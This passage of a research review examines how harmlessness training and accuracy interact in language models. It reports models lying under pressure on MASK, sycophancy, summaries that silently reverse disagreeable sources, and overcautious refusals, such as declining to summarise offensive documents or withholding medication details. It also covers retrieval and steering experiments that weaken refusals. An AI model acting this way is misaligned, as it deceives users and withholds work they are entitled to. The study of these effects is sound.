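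In one of Bai and colleagues' test cases, a user asks how American presidential elections work. One reply admits ignorance and suggests a Google search. The other gives a fluent explanation but wrongly says that there are 270 electors in total. There are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win. Anthropic's preference model strongly favoured the second reply. The researchers wrote both replies, so the replies may have differed from the model-written text the preference model was trained on. Still, a preference model that makes this mistake during training would reward the false answer.

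### Knowledge or caution?

An assistant can also score higher on TruthfulQA without knowing more, because noncommittal answers count as truthful. When told to reply "I have no comment" if it was unsure, InstructGPT tended to give truthful but uninformative answers instead of confident falsehoods, and GPT-3 was worse at this. But noncommittal replies can't explain InstructGPT's main gain, which was measured without that instruction and counting only answers that were both truthful and informative.

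Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a family of assistants fine-tuned for both conversation and safety. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) tested these models on TruthfulQA, with two fine-tuned GPT-3 models as graders. Replies counted as correct included a remark that Bitcoin's future performance is hard to predict, and "I'm just an AI, I don't have personal opinions or experiences". Both replies are reasonable, but a model could give them without knowing anything about Bitcoin or the subject of the other question.

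The multiple-choice version has a different weakness, because the wording of the options gives many answers away. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% without seeing the questions. According to *judging by the cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, and true answers also tend to be longer and more hedged. Post-training that makes a model favour cautious wording could therefore raise its score. The test's creators responded with a new multiple-choice format in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, and noted that they originally designed the test for open-ended answers. InstructGPT's results came from open-ended answers, so this flaw doesn't affect them.

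Broader tests of human feedback have been less encouraging. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested the truthfulness, toxicity, stereotyping, ethics and privacy of models trained on general-purpose preference data. Preference training didn't reliably improve results in these areas, and often made them worse.

Post-training can also make a model's mistakes more confident. *The Alignment Paradox* found that post-training increased high-confidence factual errors by a factor of 10 to 35.4 in five model families. Comparisons of different prompts and saved versions traced this to changes in the models' parameters rather than to the chat format. The total number of errors may have risen less, since some of these may have been low-confidence errors before. The increase also reflects post-training as a whole, not harmlessness data alone.

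### Models that know the truth and say something else

MASK, the honesty test by Ren and colleagues, separates a model's knowledge from what it says under pressure. Each of the 1,500 examples pairs a factual statement, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, with a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. The researchers compare the model's answer with the belief they infer from asking about the same fact three times without pressure.

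According to the summary in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the prompts include requests to invent statistics, defend an earlier falsehood, continue a draft that contains false claims, or write disinformation. None of the 30 models in the original study was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Both models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

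Across 27 models, the rank correlation between training compute and accuracy was 0.87, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The correlation between compute and honesty was −0.60. Models trained with more compute generally had more accurate beliefs but contradicted them more often. Ren and colleagues conclude that differences in honesty probably come from design choices and fine-tuning, not from capability alone.

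Harmlessness training could improve a model's honesty score on MASK while leaving its beliefs, and hence its accuracy score, unchanged. If a model refuses a prompt to write disinformation, MASK counts the refusal as an evasion rather than a lie.

Several of the same researchers had already asked whether safety tests measure anything beyond general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of standard knowledge and reasoning tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then compared these scores with the models' results on safety tests. Multiple-choice TruthfulQA had a rank correlation of 0.81 with capability, about as high as the correlation between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. A company that trains a larger model can therefore expect a better TruthfulQA result even if it does nothing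 new to improve truthfulness.

Sycophancy, however, got worse as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and resistance to sycophancy. One measure of calibration error was only weakly related to accuracy and averaged 11.5% higher in chat models than in base models. These correlations can't show what any single training stage did, but they make it hard to credit harmlessness training for a high TruthfulQA score unless the models being compared share a base model.

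### Summaries that reverse their source

Harmlessness training could make some statements less accurate if a model avoids repeating a harmful claim by misreporting the document that contains it. Zahraei and colleagues tested this with FaithConflict, a dataset of 940 pairs of documents. Each document describes a large scientific study in about 264 words, and the two documents in a pair differ only in the study's conclusion. For example, the study might conclude in one document that babies should sleep on their backs, which reduces the risk of sudden death, and in the other that they should sleep on their stomachs, which is dangerous.

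The pairs cover three kinds of claim. There are 386 in which the false version is dangerous, unscientific or prejudiced. Another 248 concern plain facts and mathematics, such as whether the Sun orbits the Earth. The remaining 306 involve contested political, moral and scientific questions, on which a model is less likely to strongly favor one side.

The researchers asked 22 models and saved versions of models to summarise each document in one sentence. Another model then judged whether the summary reported the claim as written. On a sample of 100 summaries, its verdicts on faithfulness all matched the majority view of five human annotators. A summary could include a separate note saying that the claim was false and still count as faithful, but weakening, correcting or reversing the claim counted as unfaithful, as did refusing. The main measure is

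FaithGap = faithful summaries of agreeable documents (%) − faithful summaries of disagreeable documents (%)

where a document is agreeable if its claim matches what the model treats as true. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised 99.0% of the agreeable documents and 66.7% of the disagreeable ones, which gives the largest gap, 32.3 percentage points. The smallest, 3.8 points, belonged to an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, without safety data. The gap was close to zero on contested questions for every model, so it seems to depend on a firm belief.

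Larger models often had larger gaps. In the Llama 3.1 family, the gap was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion. Saved versions of four open models show when it developed:

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
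| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

Preference training also made the changes harder to notice. When summarizing dangerous, unscientific or prejudiced documents, the larger Tulu model reversed the claim in 6.2% of summaries before the training and 46.9% after it, without any warning that would give readers a reason to check the document. Summaries with a hedge such as "allegedly", which may prompt that check, rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

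Telling models to report only what the document states, without adding their own knowledge or judgement, helped some of them. It raised GPT-4o's share of faithful summaries of disagreeable documents from 78.6% to 96.1%, though GPT-4o still summarized a study claiming that radiation always kills immediately, at any dose, as one that refuted this claim. The instruction made Gemma 3 12B less faithful, partly because it also ruled out the separate notes where the model had been stating its disagreement.

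These percentages probably overstate how often models reverse ordinary documents. FaithConflict presents each false claim as the firm conclusion of a major study. When the researchers used 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models were unfaithful in 37.2% to 45.7% of direct summaries, mostly by weakening the claims. Including responses in which the models reasoned first, only 2 of 4,592 reversed a claim.

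An unfaithful summary can still leave the reader with a true belief. A parent who reads that a study recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs gets good advice, even though the study recommended the opposite. For a regulator collecting examples of dangerous advice, the same summary is wrong and hides one of those examples. A high FaithGap therefore doesn't mean that a model is poorly informed. A model that resists false documents could even be more accurate when a search returns bad pages, if its own belief is right. A faithful summary with a clearly separated note about the error would serve both the parent and the regulator. Gemma 3 27B added such a note in 24.4% of its summaries of dangerous, unscientific or prejudiced documents.

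### How much of the gap comes from harmlessness training?

Preference training teaches many things at once, so Zahraei and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. Starting from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, they followed the Tulu 3 training recipe twice, once with all the data and once without the safety examples. A language model identified those examples, and the researchers repeated some of the others to keep the amount of training the same. After preference training, the gaps in percentage points were:

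| Documents | All training data | Safety data removed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, unscientific or prejudiced claims | 40.4 | 32.9 |
| Facts and mathematics | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Contested questions | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| All documents | 21.8 | 20.2 |

The filter removed a lot of safety training, since the model's average score on safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4. Yet the gap on dangerous, unscientific or prejudiced claims shrank by only 7.5 points, which was less than a fifth of its original size, and the gap on facts and mathematics grew.

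Zahraei and colleagues call safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on sensitive subjects. Their figures suggest a smaller role, because more than 80% of the gap on those subjects remained without the safety data. The experiment might understate the influence of safety training, since some of the remaining examples could still have taught the model to avoid offensive claims. It also covers only one base model and one training recipe.

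A preference for correct statements may explain part of the rest. The researchers gave the Tulu 3 reward model pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses to the same document. It preferred the faithful response in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions, 78.6% on dangerous, unscientific or prejudiced claims, and only 23.1% on plain factual errors, such as the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Repeating that claim would hurt nobody, so the reward model probably preferred the unfaithful response because it was correct. But when a document contained a wrong mathematical result, it usually preferred the faithful response.

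One result of the controlled experiment seems to favour harmlessness training. The model trained with safety data scored 64.3 on a set of general ability tests, compared with 59.1 for the model trained without it. However, the filter kept only examples classified with high confidence as unrelated to safety, so it probably discarded some ordinary material too, and the less varied data could explain the lower score.

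Training aimed directly at faithfulness had a larger effect. The researchers repeated the preference stage of a Tulu model's training with 1,119 pairs in which the preferred response was a faithful summary of a document the model disagreed with. This cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They didn't measure whether the model also became less safe or less capable.

### Information lost to refusals

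Refusing a request avoids false statements but also withholds true ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. After harmlessness training, it refuses 20 of them, 17 of which it would have answered correctly. It now gives 73 right answers and 7 wrong ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answers has risen from 90% to about 91%, but its users get 17 fewer correct answers and 3 fewer wrong ones.

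Accuracy rises in this example only because the model was slightly more likely to get the refused questions wrong than the others. If it would have gotten 18 of the 20 refused questions right, its accuracy would have stayed at 90%. There is no general reason to expect a model to be least accurate on dangerous subjects. For example, asking which household chemicals are dangerous to mix may be sensitive, but the answer is well documented.

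Claude Sonnet's summaries suggest that it refuses documents more for being offensive than for being false. It faithfully summarised 87.5% of the documents that made false claims about health or science, but only 25.2% of those that made prejudiced claims about groups of people. It refused to summarise 46.6% of the two kinds combined. A moderator deciding whether to remove a post needs to know what it says, and a refusal leaves them to read it without help.

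Thinking before answering can increase such refusals. Llama 3.1 8B refused to summarise 10.7% of the real health posts when asked directly, and 36.3% when it first had to reason about them. In medicine, withholding information can itself be dangerous, as when Claude Opus gave a psychiatrist the schedule but wouldn't give it to the patient who was running out of alprazolam.

### Could a good character make a model more accurate?

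Teaching a model to refuse a list of dangerous requests is a narrow form of harmlessness training. A developer could instead try to give the model a generally good character, hoping that if it cares about people, it will also care about telling them the truth. Askell and Carlsmith's constitution for Claude, for example, includes sincerity and calibration as aims, as well as avoiding harm.

Training can affect behaviour far beyond its examples. Zahraei and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a narrow task made models misbehave broadly. If bad behaviour can spread this way, good behaviour might too. Bai and colleagues attribute modest gains in honesty to a simple instruction about lying, which is also encouraging.

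But knowing what is right doesn't ensure that a model acts on it. In *Safetywashing*, more capable models did much better on a test of moral knowledge (a correlation of 0.82) but were also more sycophantic. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers may not have tried to train their character.

Concern about harm can also conflict with accurate reporting. When Claude Sonnet had to reason before summarising the disagreeable FaithConflict documents, 65.1% of its reasoning argued that the document was untrustworthy and that its claim should therefore not be reported as written. Only 10.3% of the resulting summaries were faithful. The reasoning often looked responsible, and many of the documents were false, but the user had asked for a summary of their contents.

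None of these studies trained a model's character and then measured its factual accuracy. A commitment to honesty would probably help most when a model has the right answer but gives another one, such as when it abandons a correct statement because the user disagrees. It could also make a model more likely to search or admit ignorance. But it couldn't give the model the birthday of someone who never appeared in its training data.

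## How does a change in accuracy affect harmlessness?

Greater accuracy prevents some harm, as when a model gives the correct dose of fever medicine. But a method that improves accuracy also changes the model or its prompt, which can affect how the model handles requests it should refuse. Researchers have looked for this effect after adding retrieval, altering a model's internal activity and fine-tuning.

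### Harmful questions with Wikipedia attached

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether models are safer when they answer from retrieved documents, which somebody can vet. Eleven models answered 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered each question once from memory and once with five paragraphs that a search engine had picked from Wikipedia. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

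Eight of the 11 models gave far more unsafe answers with retrieved documents than without them. For Llama 3 8B, the rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Its unsafe answers also spread from seven of 16 risk categories to all 16.

The documents were mostly not to blame. In 94.7% of cases, none of the five paragraphs contained a harmful answer to the question. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for five of the models:

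| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Unsafe documents led to unsafe answers more often than safe ones did, but they were much rarer. More than four-fifths of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers came from safe documents. Safe documents contributed 0.947 × 7.9%, or about 7.5 percentage points, to its rate of unsafe answers, while unsafe documents contributed 0.053 × 31.5%, or about 1.7 points.

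An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found that models sometimes misused a document and other times added harmful information from memory, despite instructions to use only the documents. In one case of misuse, a model was given a text about why people deny climate change and how to respond, and it wrote a misleading speech promoting denial. The researchers suspect that safety training doesn't match the task of combining information from several documents.

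Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall rate rose only to about 1%. It was also the best of the 11 models at using documents, answering 77.8% of harmless questions correctly, so a model can benefit from retrieval without becoming unsafe. Gemma 7B looked safe because it was bad at using documents. It answered only 42.5% of the harmless questions correctly and declined 22.2%, often because it wrongly concluded that the documents didn't contain the answer.

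Some of the increase may also be less alarming than it sounds, because the risk categories include unlicensed legal advice and tailored financial advice, which many users would welcome. An and colleagues acknowledge that answering a legal question from a collection of statutes might not be a violation.

### Does the document have to contain the answer?

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the effects of different documents. They had a model write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could answer, then put 346 of them to five small open models. Each model answered from memory, with the article that held the answer, with articles on the same subject that lacked it, and with unrelated articles. The table gives the share of replies that contained the requested information:

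| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Related articles | Unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Retrieval made the models more accurate on harmful questions, just as it does on harmless ones, though refusals limited the gain in some models. With the right document, Phi-4 correctly answered 91.9% of harmless questions but only 41.0% of harmful ones. Across the five models, those that did better on harmless questions tended to answer fewer harmful ones correctly (a correlation of −0.70). Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result doesn't support the idea that skill at using documents makes a model dangerous.

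Safety classifiers also flagged the most replies as harmful when the article contained the answer. With related articles, most models returned to roughly their rate without documents, but Qwen stayed well above its own. One of its replies stated that the documents lacked the information and then gave dangerous instructions from the model's memory. Yet Qwen's replies contained the expected information about as often with related documents (17.3%) as without any (15.9%). An inaccurate reply to a dangerous request may do less damage, so accuracy also affects how much harm a failed refusal can cause.

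Models behaved most safely when given unrelated articles, but largely because they declined to answer. Phi-4 declined one violent question on the grounds that its documents were about gardening and plant management. A model that declines for this reason may answer once its search engine finds a relevant page.

Related documents look less dangerous in these results than in An and colleagues' results. The questions may explain part of the difference, because *RAG-Safety-Bench* leaves out requests to write harmful content, such as the speech about climate change. A model can fulfil those requests without finding an answer in its documents.

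The absolute rates in all these studies depend on the judge. The three classifiers that Indira Saravanan and Fraser used flagged 14.1%, 16.9% and 19.6% of the same replies, but mostly agreed on which conditions were worse.

### Pages that warn against harm

A web page that argues against a harmful act can make a model more likely to help with it. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested eight open models on 320 harmful requests, with and without a relevant web page. The share of harmful answers was 28.7% without a page and 47.1% with one. On a scale from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), answers averaged 1.80 without a page, 2.25 with pages that opposed the act, for instance with safety warnings, and 1.72 with pages on unrelated subjects.

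Nawal and colleagues think that a warning brings up the subject, which makes it easier for the model to produce what it already knows. The harmful details in the answers often didn't appear on the page.

This effect varies a lot between models, and the two 2026 studies agree on the three models they both tested. Warnings raised the average for Qwen 2.5 7B from 1.97 to 2.90. They made little difference to Llama 3.1 8B (1.76 and 1.93) or Gemma 3 12B (2.02 and 1.97), and related Wikipedia articles hardly affected these two models either. Retrieval alone can't explain this difference, so each model's training probably matters.

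*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy and refusals in the same systems. With access to Wikipedia, a small Llama 3.2 model's answers to factual questions improved from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5. On one test of harmful requests, the model's refusal rate fell from 82% to 65% with Wikipedia and to about 62% with web search.

Yu and colleagues also added instructions to consider ethics and safety before searching and answering, and concluded that such prompts don't prevent the decline. That conclusion seems too strong for refusals. With the instructions, the Llama model refused 75% of the same requests when it used Wikipedia and 79% or 82% when it searched the web, depending on the software. The prompts helped GPT-4o-mini less reliably, and on one test they lowered its refusal rate with Wikipedia from 85% to 76%.

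### Do current assistants have the same problem?

The best evidence on commercial models suggests a smaller effect. When Nawal and colleagues repeated their test of opposing pages, harm scores rose by 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet. They rose by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini Flash models.

These studies don't establish how the leading models of late 2026 behave. Where they identify a commercial model by version, it is from 2025 or earlier. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because their questions would have violated the providers' terms of service, and they invite researchers with internal access to run the test.

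Commercial products also have filters around the model. Nawal and colleagues applied such a filter to the finished answers of open models, which left 5.1% of answers harmful with retrieval and 3.6% without. But it also wrongly flagged 21% to 25% of acceptable answers, so it would have withheld a lot of useful information.

### Pushing a model towards the truth

Unlike retrieval, which changes what a model reads, steering changes its internal activity directly by adding a fixed pattern while it generates an answer. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small add-on for Llama 3 8B on false answers to TruthfulQA questions to get a pattern associated with falsehood. They then steered the model away from that pattern and measured its accuracy on other TruthfulQA questions. They also counted its unsafe replies to two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and StrongReject.

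| Push away from falsehood | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe on AdvBench | Unsafe on StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At the strongest setting, the model was almost twice as accurate but complied with most harmful requests. At strength 2, accuracy rose by 1.2 points, which could easily be due to chance, and unsafe replies rose by 1.4 and 2.5 points. No setting substantially improved accuracy without weakening refusals. Two existing methods of making answers more truthful also increased unsafe replies, so the problem isn't limited to this one pattern.

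However, the experiment doesn't show that truthfulness itself weakened the refusals. A strong push in almost any direction might disrupt behaviour added by post-training, and the experiment didn't test random patterns of the same strength. Even in the best result, nearly three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

An example in the paper also suggests that a "truthful" model can become more willing to answer without becoming more reliable. Asked about race and crime, an ordinary model refuses, while the "truthful" one lists crime rates for six groups and credits the FBI. All six rates have 44 as the last two digits before the decimal point. Real statistics would almost never show that pattern, so the model probably made them up.

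Developers also don't usually use steering to make assistants more accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test preference training with a fact checker or rewards for admitting ignorance. A model trained to say "I don't know" more often might well respond differently from one pushed towards giving an answer.

### Parts that serve both purposes

The researchers looked for a cause in the model's attention heads, components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to the word being generated. They switched off one head at a time and calculated

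influence = (fall in log-probability of the false answer) − (fall in log-probability of the true answer)

A positive value means the head supports the false answer, because the false answer loses more probability without it. They used the same approach to find heads that support refusals, and a notable number of heads appeared in both groups. They argue that steering suppresses the heads that produce falsehoods and so also weakens refusals.

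Other work suggests that a model may use some of the same mechanisms to decline questions it can't answer and questions it shouldn't. Lim and colleagues found that suppressing abstention weakened refusal, and in Claude, recognising a familiar name switches off a default tendency to decline. But the test format could have exaggerated the overlap between the two groups of heads. Both searches used questions with two options, labelled A and B, so heads that only help the model choose a letter might have appeared in both groups.

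### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

If the parts are shared, ordinary fine-tuning could also weaken refusals by accident. Mahmoud and colleagues propose to prevent this by identifying the directions in a model's activity that matter for refusals and keeping training away from them. They use a sparse autoencoder to separate these directions from those associated with false answers. At each step of fine-tuning, they then change the update g to

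g′ = g − Π(g)

where Π(g) is the part of the update that lies along the refusal directions. If an update would move the model 3 units along a refusal direction and 4 units along an unrelated one, the method removes the 3 and keeps the 4.

They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on commonsense questions. The accuracy figures below are averages over seven tests, mostly of reasoning. In the last two rows, 10% of the training examples were harmful requests with harmful replies.

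| Version of the model | Accuracy | Unsafe on AdvBench | Unsafe on StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 67.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.4% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Protected fine-tuning | 75.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, with harmful examples | 75.4% | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| Protected, with harmful examples | 73.6% | 4.0% | 1.9% |

With clean data, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9 points and unsafe replies by about 2 points at most, a much better trade-off than steering. Protection removed that small loss of safety but reduced the accuracy gain by 1.3 points. It made a far larger difference when the data included harmful examples. Protecting randomly chosen directions worked much less well, leaving 40.0% of AdvBench replies and 23.0% of StrongReject replies unsafe with this harmful data. The method therefore seems to have found directions that matter for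 refusals.

The paper claims a larger accuracy gain, about 19 points over another fine-tuning method. That comparison relies on a printed average of 56.15% for the other method, but that method's individual scores average about 68.7%.

The effect on truthfulness was small. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the model scored 34.8% before fine-tuning, 33.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 36.5% with protection. The researchers didn't combine protection with steering, so it's unknown whether steering would still produce large gains if the model kept its refusals. Protection solves a practical problem in fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that developers can remove the trade-off seen in the steering experiment.

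### Training on falsehoods

A developer can also make a model less accurate by training it on false statements. Betley and colleagues showed that narrow fine-tuning can produce broad misbehaviour, which is known as emergent misalignment. OpenAI reported in 2025 that training on wrong advice in a single field could cause it too, and that retraining on correct data reversed much of the misalignment. On this evidence, accurate training data protects harmlessness as well as accuracy.

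The steering experiment seems to contradict this. When Mahmoud and colleagues steered their model slightly towards falsehood, its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 14.4% to 10.7%, but it didn't comply with more harmful requests. Its rate of unsafe replies fell from 0.8% to 0.2% on AdvBench and stayed at 0.3% on StrongReject.

Both results could be right, because they concern different kinds of harm. AdvBench and StrongReject test whether a model complies with dangerous requests. Emergent misalignment also includes bad behaviour that nobody asked for. A model could keep refusing to help with a crime while giving reckless answers to innocent questions, and a refusal test wouldn't detect the change.

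The kind of falsehood may matter too. Wrong medical advice is harmful as well as false, so a model trained on it may learn to disregard the user's welfare rather than to disregard facts. By contrast, many of TruthfulQA's false answers are misconceptions that people repeat in good faith. To test whether the harm or the falsehood causes broad misbehaviour, researchers could train one model on harmful errors and another on equally obvious but trivial ones, such as wrong dates for old battles. If only the harmful errors caused it, accuracy in general would matter less for harmlessness than these results suggest.

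### One correction or two?

In *From Vigilance to Veracity*, a master's dissertation, Dasgupta (2025) attributes both falsehoods and unsafe answers to "concept misalignment", a drift in the model's internal representations. A system called ARREST uses a small external network to detect and correct this drift while the main model's parameters stay fixed. The network has about 33 million parameters, roughly 0.4% as many as the main model. It is meant to make the model respond to unsafe requests with soft refusals suited to the context instead of flat ones.

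Dasgupta reports that ARREST corrects both kinds of error and is more versatile than models trained with human feedback, particularly in producing soft refusals. But this doesn't prove that the errors have the same cause, since a network can learn two separate corrections. If they were one defect, pushing a model towards the truth should also have made it safer, but in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment it made the model less safe. *ARREST* (2026), a later paper on the system, adds that the system's success depends on the quality and coverage of its training data, that the reasons for individual corrections aren't always clear, and that someone could use similar mechanisms to make a model behave badly.

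Accuracy and harmlessness can be trained together even if they don't have a common cause. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan et al., 2025) trained models that search for information before answering. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers up to twice as often with search as without it. Training them only to answer questions correctly increased this to as much as three times as often. Accuracy clearly improved, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the increase in harmful answers.

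The researchers then mixed ordinary questions with harmful requests and rewarded each kind differently. Leaving aside small adjustments for format, the rewards were:

- For an ordinary question, 1 if the answer matches the known correct one and 0 if it doesn't.
- For a harmful request, a score from 1 to 4 for helpfulness if the answer is safe, and a penalty if it is unsafe.
- For each search made in response to a harmful request, a bonus if the query is safe and a penalty if it isn't.

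The helpfulness score discourages flat refusals. If someone asks how to track another person without consent, an explanation of the law scores higher than "I can't help with that". The reward for queries applies earlier, before a bad search can bring dangerous material into the prompt.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model for both accuracy and safety reduced harmful answers by more than 90% across three sets of harmful requests. Its accuracy on ordinary questions was comparable to that of an agent trained only for accuracy. The experiment used small models and relied on a language model to judge which answers were safe. Still, it is better evidence about the trade-off between accuracy and safety than steering is, because it trained models for both together and measured both.

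If accuracy and refusals depend on some of the same parts of a model, changing one without checking the other is risky, which favours training them together. That training may still need a separate reward for each. Zhan and colleagues needed known answers to judge accuracy and a separate judge for safety, and the agent that learned only from the known answers became more dangerous.

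## How do current models compare on accuracy and on harmlessness?

Training experiments like SafeSearch can isolate the effect of a reward, but they mostly use small models. Comparing released assistants is a rougher test, but on a much larger scale. If training a model to be harmless also made it accurate, models that do equally well on harmlessness should do about equally well on accuracy, and a developer that tightens its safety rules should see fewer false answers.

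Released models also differ in size, training text and post-training. If they ranked in the same order on accuracy and harmlessness, that would prove little, because the richest developers might do better at everything. A clear mismatch between the two rankings would be more informative.

### Right answers and wrong guesses

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures what models know and how often they guess. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) criticize most tests for rewarding guessing, as Kalai and colleagues do. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Models answer in their own words, without search, and another model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or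 not attempted.

The test reports three numbers:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it skipped.
- The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions:

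| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold model | 60 | 34 | 6 | 34/40 = 85% | 26 |
| Cautious model | 45 | 5 | 50 | 5/55 = 9% | 40 |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer rather than declining to answer when it doesn't have the right one. The bold model's rate is 85%, although only 36% of the answers it gives are wrong (34 out of 94).

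The bold model gets 15 more questions right, so someone who can check every answer might prefer it. A patient who can't check would be safer with the cautious model, because only a tenth of its answers are wrong. The cautious model has the higher net score, which, like Kalai and colleagues' penalty, deducts 1 point for a wrong answer.

### Different companies lead on each measure

Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with version 1.1 in October 2026. It cut the 6,000 questions by half, removing those that had become too easy and 600 it had already published, and added some new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so results from the two aren't directly comparable.

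The table shows the leaders at three points in time. The November 2025 results come from Artificial Analysis (2025) and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, the spring 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, and the latest from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Date and version | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, v1 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Claude models (Anthropic) |
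| Spring 2026, v1 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), 57% | Grok 4.20 (xAI), 17% |
| Late 2026, v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 79% | Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon (Google), 4% |

Models have improved a lot. In November 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and Gemini 3 Pro led with a net score of 13. Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on a version of the test that is harder for most models.

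No company led on both accuracy and hallucination rate at any of the three points in time, and Anthropic and Google have swapped places. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model of late 2025, but The Decoder put its hallucination rate at 88%. A year later, Google has the two models with the lowest hallucination rates, and Anthropic has the most accurate model.

Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score (correct minus wrong) of 67, so it must answer about 12% wrongly. Its hallucination rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of all questions it didn't get right, is therefore roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon gives fewer than 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its accuracy can't be much above 66%, because with so few errors a higher figure would give it one of the three best net scores, all of which belong to Fable 5.2 at different settings. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon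 AI model* (Martindale, 2026) reports benchmark claims that Carbon is the frontier model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon does hallucinate least on this measure, but Fable 5.2 answers at least 13 more questions in every 100 correctly.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the lowest rate after the two Gemini models, at 8%. A model of that size can't have stored many obscure facts, so it probably declines most of the questions.

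Artificial Analysis suggested in 2025 that Grok 4's size (3 trillion parameters, according to Elon Musk) may have helped its accuracy. This agrees with Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models recall more publications. How often a model guesses seems to depend much more on what its developer rewards than on its size. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini had similar knowledge but very different error rates. Google also seems to have taught its models to abstain within a year, though the test can't show how.

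Artificial Analysis gives developers a reason to do this by counting the hallucination rate in its Intelligence Index, an overall score for each model. Accuracy has a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucinations a weight of 5%. With these weights, a model near the top can answer more questions correctly, make no new mistakes, and still score slightly lower overall. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong and skips 9, roughly as Fable 5.2 does. If it correctly answers one of the skipped questions, its accuracy rises to 80%, which adds 0.10 points to the index. But its hallucination rate also rises, from 12/21 to 12/20, which subtracts 0.14 points.

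### More guarded models that guess more

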